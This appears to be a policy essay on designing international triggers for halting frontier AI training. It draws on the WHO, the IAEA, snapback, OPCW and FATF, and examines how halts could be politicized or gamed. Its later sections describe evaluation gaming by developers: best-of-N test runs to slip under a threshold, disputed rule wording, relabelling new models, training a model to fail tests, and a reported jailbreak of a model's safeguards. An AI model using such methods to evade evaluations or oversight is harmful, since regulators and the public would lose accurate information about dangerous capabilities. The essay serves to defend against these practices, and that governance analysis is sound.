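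Ten days after the American order, 15 countries had some form of travel restriction, according to Jean Kaseya, head of Africa's disease control agency. Cullinan (2026), in *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises*, reports that Kaseya was particularly angry about South Sudan, which had no suspected cases. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) attributes the tighter rules to the declaration itself. Uganda objected to the bans, according to AFP's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions*, but it too restricted movement across its border with Congo. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) describes trucks of perishable food waiting there for days.

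These governments understandably wanted to protect their own people, but a health ministry that finds the next outbreak now has good reason to expect that reporting it will hurt the country's trade. The regulations do little to prevent this. A state may go beyond WHO's recommendations if it has a scientific justification and no less restrictive measure would work. If its measures seriously interfere with travel, it must explain them within 48 hours and review them within three months. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but can't overrule it.

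The problem would be worse for AI because dangerous models are easier to hide than epidemics. Sick people go to hospitals and cross borders, so WHO often learns of an outbreak without the government's help. When a model first shows a dangerous capability in testing, perhaps only a few dozen employees know about it.

Suppose that reporting such a result would cost a company $1 billion in delayed products. If it keeps quiet, there is a 20% chance that somebody finds out, and then it loses the same $1 billion and pays a fine of *F* billion. Honesty is the cheaper choice when

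0.2 × (1 + *F*) > 1,

so the fine has to exceed $4 billion. If the agreement halves the loss for companies that report promptly, the right-hand side falls to 0.5 and a fine of just over $1.5 billion is enough. Better detection also helps. With a 50% chance of discovery and no discount for honesty, the fine would need to exceed only $1 billion.

This loss depends on the scope of the halt. If only the model that failed its test has to stop, as in the 2025 text of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the honest company falls behind its rivals, much as a travel ban hurts the country that reported an outbreak. If everyone has to stop, the company still loses time but doesn't fall behind. This is a good argument for a general halt, even a short one, and it applies however dangerous the other companies' models are.

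States need similar protection. If State B reports a dangerous model and State A responds by banning State B's AI products or cutting off its chip supply, State B won't report the next one. The treaty should prohibit such penalties for anything a state discloses itself and allow them only for concealment.

### Recommending a measure and ordering a halt

WHO grades its recommendations by how exposed each country is. *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (WHO, 2026) gives the longest list to countries with Ebola cases, including screening at all exits. It advises their neighbours to prepare laboratories and response teams, and all other countries mainly to inform travellers and be ready to handle a case. An AI agreement could likewise place the heaviest duties on states that host frontier developers, while other states might only have to report large chip purchases.

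But recommendations are too weak for the halt itself. During the Ebola epidemic, many governments did more than WHO recommended, partly because foreign travellers and traders bore most of the burden. A training halt would hurt a government's own companies, so governments would be tempted to do less than an international body recommended. Governments' slow response to COVID-19 in February 2020 probably better predicts how they would behave.

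States let the director-general declare an emergency, even against the experts' advice, partly because they remain free to ignore WHO's recommendations. State B would be far more reluctant to let one official, possibly from a country friendly to State A, idle its data centres. A and B could reasonably let a single official issue a watch or start a provisional halt, but not extend the halt.

The declaration and the duty to obey it can also come from different agreements. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that member states adopted in 2025, has no emergency procedure of its own. It relies on the director-general's declaration under the health regulations, and that declaration would trigger legal duties for the treaty's parties. Similarly, A and B could let an international official declare that a model has met the condition, and write the duty to stop training into their own laws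 beforehand. Neither government would then have to pass a new law during a crisis, though each would still have to enforce the existing one against its own companies.

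## How nuclear, chemical and financial bodies find a breach

A finding of non-compliance is an accusation that a party broke a promise, whereas declaring a health emergency accuses nobody, since a country breaks no rule by having an outbreak. Whoever makes the finding needs evidence about what people did, which usually takes longer to gather than counting cases of a disease. The accused party will also fight the finding because penalties may follow.

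States A and B need both kinds of decision. The agreement left State B's company free to train, so it breaks no rule by training a model that meets the trigger. The company commits a breach if it hides the test results or keeps training after the halt begins.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building any. Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement, in which it promises to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors confirm that none has gone to weapons. Arms Control Law's *Does Noncompliance with a CSA Per Se Constitute Breach of the NPT?* (2013) traces the procedure for a suspected breach to Article XII of the agency's statute:

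1. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the state's declarations with its records, with samples and with what they see on site. They report any non-compliance to the director general.
2. **Report.** The director general passes the report to the Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit.
3. **Finding.** The Board votes on whether the state has failed to comply, and calls on it to put things right. A simple majority of those voting is enough.
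4. **Referral.** The Board reports the breach to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. **Response.** The Council can make demands, impose sanctions or do nothing. A resolution needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

Inspectors supply the evidence, but governments vote on the finding, and the statute sets no deadline for that vote or for the referral. At a 2009 event, the nuclear policy expert James Acton called the Council's inability to respond quickly and robustly the "central problem" (summarised in Carnegie Endowment 2009).

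The definition of a breach is also loose. In VCDNP's *IAEA Safeguards, Diversion and Non-Compliance*, John Carlson concludes that non-compliance means violating a provision essential to the agreement's purpose, which can include refusing to cooperate. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, asks in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009) how non-compliance differs from a minor reporting oversight. The Board never reported South Korea or Egypt to the Council, though both had failed to declare some nuclear work, and Goldschmidt wanted it to explain why. Iran cited such inconsistencies in its own defence.

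### Three and a half years to refer Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites. By November 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had given its Board a detailed list of Iran's failures to report nuclear material and activities. According to NTI, the Board responded by warning that it would meet immediately to consider all its options if "further serious failures" came to light.

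ElBaradei and the governments of France, Germany and Britain had resisted American pressure for a referral. Dawn quotes ElBaradei's fear that the Council might not act and that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea had. This worry was reasonable, since the Board had referred North Korea in February 2003 and the Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after a nuclear test. Delaying the referral also gave the Europeans something to bargain with, and Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment for much of this period.

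The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, the month after Iran restarted work on converting uranium. Kerr reports in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* that the vote was 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. The resolution relied on failures set out in the November 2003 report. Evidence of a breach had been available for 22 months, so the main change was in governments' willingness to act on it.

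The Board referred Iran to the Council in February 2006. The Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and imposed its first sanctions that December.

### The finding of June 2025

The second case took even longer. From 2019, inspectors asked Iran to explain traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. The Board passed five resolutions calling for cooperation before finding Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), concerns three sites from a programme that Iran had run until the early 2000s. Much of the evidence was therefore over 20 years old, although the failure to cooperate was recent.

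In the same resolution, the Board found that inspectors were "not able to verify" that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons. This finding doesn't require proof that Iran diverted anything, so inspectors can reach it much sooner. It resembles the "cannot be ruled out" standard that AI companies used in 2025.

The Board put off deciding when to refer the case. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States later joined in. An Israeli attack was already being discussed, so the vote may have made little difference to the timing. Iran then suspended cooperation, and inspectors lost track of its stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which they had last estimated at 440.9 kg. With further enrichment, that could be enough for ten bombs (ABC News, *UN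 nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

Further votes did not restore inspectors' access. After the IAEA Board passed a resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In June 2026, the Board regretted that Iran had done nothing in 12 months to remedy its breach (IAEA, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*). Iran says the strikes have made safe access to the damaged facilities "materially impossible".

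The Board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China oppose the referral.

Fifteen months passed between the finding and the referral. If AI capability grew by 1.5 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in the earlier calculation, it would rise by more than 22 points in that time, which is more than twice the 11-point safety margin in that example.

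### How snapback reversed the veto

UN sanctions on Iran returned by a separate route a year before the referral. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Council lifted its sanctions. The Western governments wanted a way to restore them that Russia and China could not block, so the Council's resolution endorsing the deal included a "snapback" clause.

Under this clause, any participant in the deal can notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). If it doesn't adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

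Suppose France wants sanctions and the other 14 members of the Security Council don't. France can't impose them under the usual procedure, but under snapback it can give notice and veto the resolution that would continue sanctions relief, and the sanctions return 30 days after the notice. This is a form of reverse consensus, in which a measure takes effect unless a stated body agrees to stop it.

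France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September for lack of votes, not because of a veto. The United Nations recorded 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions. A later attempt to delay the sanctions also failed, and they returned on 27 September.

Russia, China and Iran deny that this happened. In China, Iran and Russia's *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025), they call the attempt "legally and procedurally flawed", and they hold that the sanctions ended for good when the 2015 resolution expired that day. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sets out their arguments:

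- **Skipped steps.** The deal has its own procedure for disputes, and the Europeans did not complete it. They started it in 2020, but the commission that should have heard the complaint never met.
- **Broken promises.** The Europeans had failed to deliver the trade and finance that the deal promised Iran, so they could not rely on its other terms.
- **Bad faith.** Iran had signed a new agreement on inspections on 9 September, and the Europeans went ahead anyway.

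The first argument is the most awkward for the Europeans because they had earlier used it to reject Iran's reasons for cutting back its commitments. Sedehi says the steps would take up to 15, 15, 15 and 5 days. Adding the 30 days in the Council gives up to 80 days, so the Europeans would have had to begin by about 30 July to finish before the resolution expired. However, the snapback clause itself requires only a notification. The Europeans also say they offered to postpone the deadline and that Iran "did not engage seriously", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

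Somebody still has to recognise that an automatic clause has taken effect. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. According to Iran's foreign minister, in remarks carried by Iran International, thirteen Council members rejected its notice as invalid. The UN's staff did nothing to restore the sanctions. In 2025, the staff put the sanctions list back online under the same clause, despite Russian objections.

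Snapback also left enforcement subject to the usual veto. A committee of all 15 Council members oversees the sanctions, and Sedehi points out that a single objection can block its decisions. Russia or China can therefore stop it from listing new companies or pursuing violations. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that both voted against holding a meeting on the subject in June 2026. They lost, but the committee remained deadlocked.

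If States A and B adopt this mechanism, they should state exactly what a valid notice contains and which steps, if any, must come before it. They should also ensure that inspections continue without a further vote. Otherwise State B could accept that a halt has begun and then block every inspection meant to check it.

### Inspectors and intelligence in Iraq

Governments sometimes act on their own evidence instead. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to prove that it had disarmed. Hans Blix's inspectors searched for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while ElBaradei's agency searched for nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain said their intelligence already showed that Iraq had forbidden weapons, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the Council in February 2003.

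On 7 March, ElBaradei reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and some aluminium tubes that American officials had linked to uranium enrichment were probably for rockets. Blix's teams had found no stockpiles, but Iraq could not account for all the anthrax and nerve agent it had once made. Blix warned against assuming the missing material existed, and said the remaining work would take months.

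The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March without a Council vote authorising the invasion. The inspectors had been working for 16 weeks. An American-led search team later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

Inspectors can be wrong too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq. But in 2003 inspectors could check specific claims on the ground, and they found several to be false. If State A has intelligence that State B is hiding a dangerous model, that should be enough to send inspectors within days, but not enough to impose a penalty. Iraq's failure to show that it had destroyed its weapons was a good reason to keep inspecting, but the US and British governments treated it as evidence that Iraq still had them.

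### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. From 2014, its investigators in Syria could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but at first they could not identify who. A joint body with the UN could name those responsible, and in October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, criticised the joint body's methods and vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

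Britain and other governments then took the matter to the treaty's members, none of whom had a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes and got 77%. Russia argued that the members had gone beyond the treaty and taken over a job that belonged to the Security Council.

In its first report, published in April 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. The organisation's members suspended Syria's voting rights a year after the report, four years after the attacks. That is a mild penalty for using nerve gas, although the findings may still help prosecutors.

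Most of the conflict was over blame. Separating what happened from who is responsible would also help A and B. Evaluators can establish that a model has a capability without deciding whether its developer knew about it, and the halt should depend only on the capability.

### A public list with no treaty behind it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. It has no treaty and can't fine anyone. Assessors examine each country's laws and how well they work, and FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists.

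Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix their problems under an action plan. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), FATF does not ask banks to treat these countries with extra caution, but it does encourage governments to take the list into account. In October 2026 the harsher black list contained Iran, North Korea and Burma, and FATF called for countermeasures against the first two. The US Treasury told American banks to consider both lists in their policies, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports.

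Even being on the grey list seems to be expensive for a country. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduces the money flowing into the country by 7.6% of GDP on average. *Soft Law, Hard Consequences* (Bello, 2026) describes how the standards shape national laws although they are not binding.

Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, wants a comparable system for AI. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model, because states built nuclear weapons in identifiable facilities while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Banks are a closer match, since they compete across borders and no single bank can contain the risk. FATF's approach also avoids decades of treaty ratification.

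In Wagman's version, governments would first agree on the gravest risks and then on criteria that measure results instead of prescribing technical methods. Panels from the public and private sectors would judge whether companies and states meet the criteria. Those that do would gain market access, while the rest would face rising costs. An understanding between the United States and China would be essential, but Wagman thinks only a broader group such as the G20 could sustain the pressure. In a later essay, Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

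Wagman's objection to the nuclear model applies more to using AI than to frontier training, which still needs large data centres that inspectors can find. FATF is also slow. Bosnia and Herzegovina joined the grey list in June 2026, 18 months after its evaluation. Haiti has been on it since 2021, and every deadline in its plan has passed. Public listing can't do much when a government lacks the means to comply.

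A bigger problem is that the method may not work on the countries that matter most for a halt. A small country suffers when foreign banks avoid it, but the United States and China control much of the trade and technology that others would have to withhold. According to Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, FATF and two other bodies concluded in December 2026 that the United States was falling short in fighting money laundering. Whether FATF now lists the United States will be a useful test of whether the method works on powerful countries.

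### How long each case took

| Case | Who found | Who decided | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2002–06 | IAEA inspectors | IAEA Board, then Security Council | 3½ years from disclosure to referral | Sanctions from December 2006 |
| Iran, 2019–26 | IAEA inspectors | IAEA Board | About 6 years to a finding, 15 months more to a referral | No Council action expected |
| Snapback, 2025 | France, Germany and Britain | Nobody, unless the Council voted to continue relief | 30 days | Sanctions returned, though Russia and China deny it |
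| Iraq, 2002–03 | UN and IAEA inspectors, against American and British intelligence | The United States and its allies | 16 weeks of inspections | Invasion |
| Syria, attacks of March 2017 | OPCW investigators | The treaty's members | 3 years to a finding, 1 more to a penalty | Loss of voting rights |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2024–26 | Expert assessors | FATF | 18 months from evaluation to listing | Action plan and closer attention from banks |

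### A halt without a culprit

Snapback was by far the quickest of the formal procedures, because it took effect unless the Council voted to stop it. A and B could use the same default for a halt that is nobody's fault. Once evaluators report that a model has passed the agreed tests, training would stop in both countries unless both governments voted to continue. The report would name the model and give its results without judging the company. It could rest on a lower standard of proof than an accusation, since it would not single anyone out for punishment.

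Suppose State B's model completes 31 research projects, one more than the pass mark. Everyone halts on that evidence, whether the company reports the result the same day or hides it for two months. The company owes nothing if it reports the same day, but hiding the result leads to a separate inquiry into the concealment. That inquiry can take a year and require strong proof without delaying the halt.

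Under international rules, aviation accident investigators look for causes and leave blame and liability to others, partly so that pilots and engineers will talk to them. AI researchers would probably speak more freely on the same terms.

The IAEA's "not able to verify" finding would be useful when a state refuses access, but a refusal should halt only that state's training. If it halted training everywhere, a state that had fallen behind could stop its rival just by locking out the evaluators.

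FATF also offers a model for lifting a halt. Each country on its grey list has a published set of tasks. In June 2026 FATF judged that Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco had substantially completed theirs, and called for visits to check that the reforms were working. It removed all four from the list in October. A and B could publish what developers must show before training resumes, and have evaluators confirm it on site. They could also run evaluations like FATF's before any trigger is met, to check whether each state has the laws and staff to stop a training run.

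## How the decision can be politicized or gamed

Suppose State B's new model can complete 31 of the 40 research projects, one more than the pass mark. State B's government might accept the result but still refuse to halt, because its leading company would lose billions. The decision would then be politicized, meaning that it follows interests instead of evidence. Gaming means shaping the evidence to get the decision one wants. For example, the company might give the model half the usual time so that it completes only 28 projects.

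Politicization is usually easier to see than gaming, because a government that ignores a published finding has to do so in public, while successful gaming leaves only the record of an ordinary failed test. Both can also cause an unnecessary halt. If State A's companies are behind State B's, its government might demand a halt on thin evidence, or insist on tests that State B's models happen to do well on.

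### When hiding a result pays

Say a company discovers privately that its model meets the trigger. Let *G* be what it gains by hiding the result and training on, *p* the chance that somebody finds out, and *L* everything it loses in that case. Hiding the result pays on average when

*G* > *pL*.

If the gain is $5 billion and the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty must exceed $5 billion / 0.3, or about $16.7 billion, to make honesty the better choice. This total includes any profit the authorities take back. If they recover the whole $5 billion, a further fine of $11.7 billion is enough.

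| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $5 billion gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | $50 billion |
| 30% | $16.7 billion |
| 60% | $8.3 billion |
| 90% | $5.6 billion |

Existing penalties are tiny compared with what a company could gain by breaking the rules. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A fine of that size would not deter a company that stood to gain $5 billion from a violation, even if it were certain to be caught.

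The largest developers could afford much bigger fines. In September OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A $16.7 billion fine would be about 1.2% of that. But a startup worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so at a 30% chance of detection no fine would deter it. To deter it, States A and B would have to make detection more likely or hold executives personally liable.

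Governments are even harder to deter, because they may want the lead for military reasons and their rival can't fine them. The main risk for a state that cheats is that its rival will resume training, which is a serious threat only if the cheating state wanted the halt in the first place.

### How companies stay below a threshold

Gallagher's article draws on the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time.

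A company can easily get a score just under the limit by running the test several times and reporting only the best result. Suppose the limit is a 50% rate of lying, a model's true rate is 52%, and each run of the test has a standard error of 2 points. A single run will score below 50% about 16% of the time, but the best of five runs will do so 58% of the time, without any change to the model. Some models will also score just under the limit by chance, so such a score doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the test.

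Companies can also dispute what their own rules mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Critics argued that its framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. OpenAI may well have meant that, but no outside body could settle the question before the release.

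Another method is to treat a new model as an old one. Google had promised to repeat its evaluations after any material increase in performance. That same February, it released an updated Gemini 3 "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, which made the group suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

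A critic of the companies reported these cases, and none involved a halt. Still, they show how much discretion a developer has when it writes the rule, runs the test and interprets the result. Under a treaty, a company would have far more money at stake in each of those steps.

### The retreat from pledges to pause

Anthropic's original pledge to pause was weaker than many people thought. GovAI explains that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even so, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger".

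When Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, it cited its ambiguous test results, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the possibility that a single company could not meet the higher safety requirements alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* the incentive not to declare that its models had reached the upper thresholds. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe the company actually made unreasonable calls, but he thinks risk reports will be more honest without that pressure.

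Karnofsky's admission is unusually good evidence that a trigger with burdensome consequences can distort a finding, because he was close to the decisions and the admission is unflattering. But it also supports the change he wanted, so he had an interest in making it.

The timing also drew suspicion, because Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the upper thresholds within two years, and the company dropped its pledge to pause before that happened. Karnofsky replies that abandoning the pledge at the last moment would have looked worse, and that no frontier company would have paused for long on its own. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first, partly because it makes releasing a dangerous model more likely, but they came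 to prefer it to a pledge that the company would not have kept.

OpenAI has loosened its rules as well. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In August 2026, days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework. Axios reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. That is a good reason to revise it, but a company that rewrites its rules while one of them may apply to its model will look as if it is making them easier to satisfy.

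Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a review for the Future of Life Institute that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old policies with the new ones. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) adds that the current frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

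A treaty would address Anthropic's complaint about acting alone, because its competitors would have to stop too, but it would increase the pressure that Karnofsky describes. A and B should require both governments to agree to any change in the trigger, and apply the change only to models whose training starts afterwards. A company then couldn't escape a halt by getting the rule changed while its model was in training.

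### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected partners could use Mythos. The order restricted access and left training alone, so it wasn't a halt. Still, it is the clearest recent case of a government acting against a frontier model on disputed evidence. The main events were these:

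- **9 June:** Anthropic released both models.
- **11 June:** Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak.
- **12 June:** The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.
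- **30 June:** The department lifted the order, and access returned the next day.

David Sacks, giving the government's side, said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

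The government also worried about foreign access. The letter to Anthropic cited a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, according to the headline of Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already gained access. Anthropic says officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations with it.

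Anthropic disputes most of the rest. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and that on the first call it got no details and was given 90 minutes to take the model down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and argues that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every frontier developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

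Those tests are good evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. But they don't show that officials were wrong to worry. A small hole in the safeguards might have been a sign of larger ones, and the model was exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic itself expected that people would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of abilities.

The history between the administration and Anthropic raised suspicion about the motives for the order. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for military contractors, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between the order and that dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security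 hawkery".

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives evidence for both readings. The government had known about the planned release and had not objected, which makes a long-prepared attack on the company less likely. The warning came from Amazon, which had an obvious reason not to damage Anthropic because it was a major investor. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the response was "way out of line" with its contents.

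The legal basis was also odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter covered every foreign national, even though it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, and that it didn't explain which military uses the models enabled. The essay also doubts that sending a prompt to a model and reading the answer counts as an export. Officials may have used the rule because it was the only tool that worked quickly, but stretching it makes even a sincere decision look like a pretext.

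A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed there had been no review across departments and said the rules did not require one. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the finding came before the decision or was written to fit it.

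The way the order ended also shows how a government could use a halt as leverage. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. These are reasonable security measures, and the company presents some of them as its own proposals. But a government that can stop a company first and discuss terms afterwards could ask for things unrelated to danger. If State A treated State B's leading company this way, hardly anyone in State B would believe safety was the reason.

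### When the leaders ask for a slowdown

Companies can also push for a halt because it suits them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company helped shape the wording of the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism. Its planned share sale might value it at more than $2 trillion. Both companies would gain from a halt that kept developers in their current rankings. Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether such calls serve competitive interests, though the resignation of an Anthropic researcher and the Hugging Face breach made the concern behind them much harder to dismiss.

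People with no shares in AI companies have made similar requests. In September, five state legislators behind the strictest US AI laws asked developers to negotiate a common pacing framework that third parties could verify. Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, said such a framework was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Politicians have their own reasons to sound tough on technology, but these legislators are unlikely to be trying to protect Anthropic's lead.

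Executives can believe in a danger and also profit from warning about it, so the terms a company will accept are a more useful guide to its motives than its executives' sincerity. A company that wants a halt for safety's sake should agree to stop using its best unreleased model for research and to let outsiders decide when the halt ends. There is good reason to doubt the motives of a company that supports a halt only if it can keep both advantages.

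### Racing before the halt

An expected halt can speed up the progress it is meant to stop. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. Between 12 September and 30 October, the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada.

AI developers would have a similar incentive, because a halt preserves any lead a party has when it begins. Suppose State B's companies normally gain 1.5 points a month on a capability index, but can gain 2.5 by spending much more. Over six months, the extra spending gives State B a 6-point lead. Without a halt, State A might erase that lead within a few months by spending more itself. If a two-year halt begins before State A catches up, State B keeps its lead for those two years, which makes the extra spending worthwhile. State A can work this out too and will probably also spend more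 before the halt.

The sprint also makes the existing safety margin too small. With the four-month delay and the measurement error assumed earlier, growth of 2.5 points a month requires a margin of about 15 points instead of 11. If the negotiators set the trigger using the old pace, the halt will come too late.

The timing of a halt is harder to predict with a capability trigger than with a fixed date, but the companies with the best models will be the first to know when one is near. A leader that sees its next model approaching the threshold can delay the test and start as many training runs as possible in the meantime. A company further behind will hurry to catch up before another company's model triggers the halt.

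A and B could reduce the incentive to rush by counting chips from the day they sign and by not exempting runs already under way. They could also let developers who are behind keep training up to a fixed level well below the trigger. A company that knew it could still reach that level during the halt would have less reason to rush, but more companies would end up close to dangerous capabilities.

### Protecting the evidence

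If the states fix the tests in advance, neither can choose the ones that suit it once it knows the results. They should also fix the number of runs and count every run, so that no one can repeat a test until the score looks right. The rule must specify which models it covers, or a company can do what xAI did and declare that its model is not the kind covered. The weakness of fixing the tests in advance is that developers can train their models around them.

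Secret test items, with sealed copies that both states can open in a dispute, make it harder to train a model to pass or fail. But anyone who writes or inspects the items might leak them, and a company that obtained them could train its model to fail the test.

Independent pay for evaluators is just as important. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that when companies choose and pay their own auditors, as under a new Illinois law, auditors will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the government license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. That works within one country, but between A and B, money from either government is also partisan, so both would need to pay several years' budget into a common fund from which neither could withdraw money. Even then, an evaluator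 might hope for a better-paid job at one of the companies, and banning such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts.

### Protecting the decision

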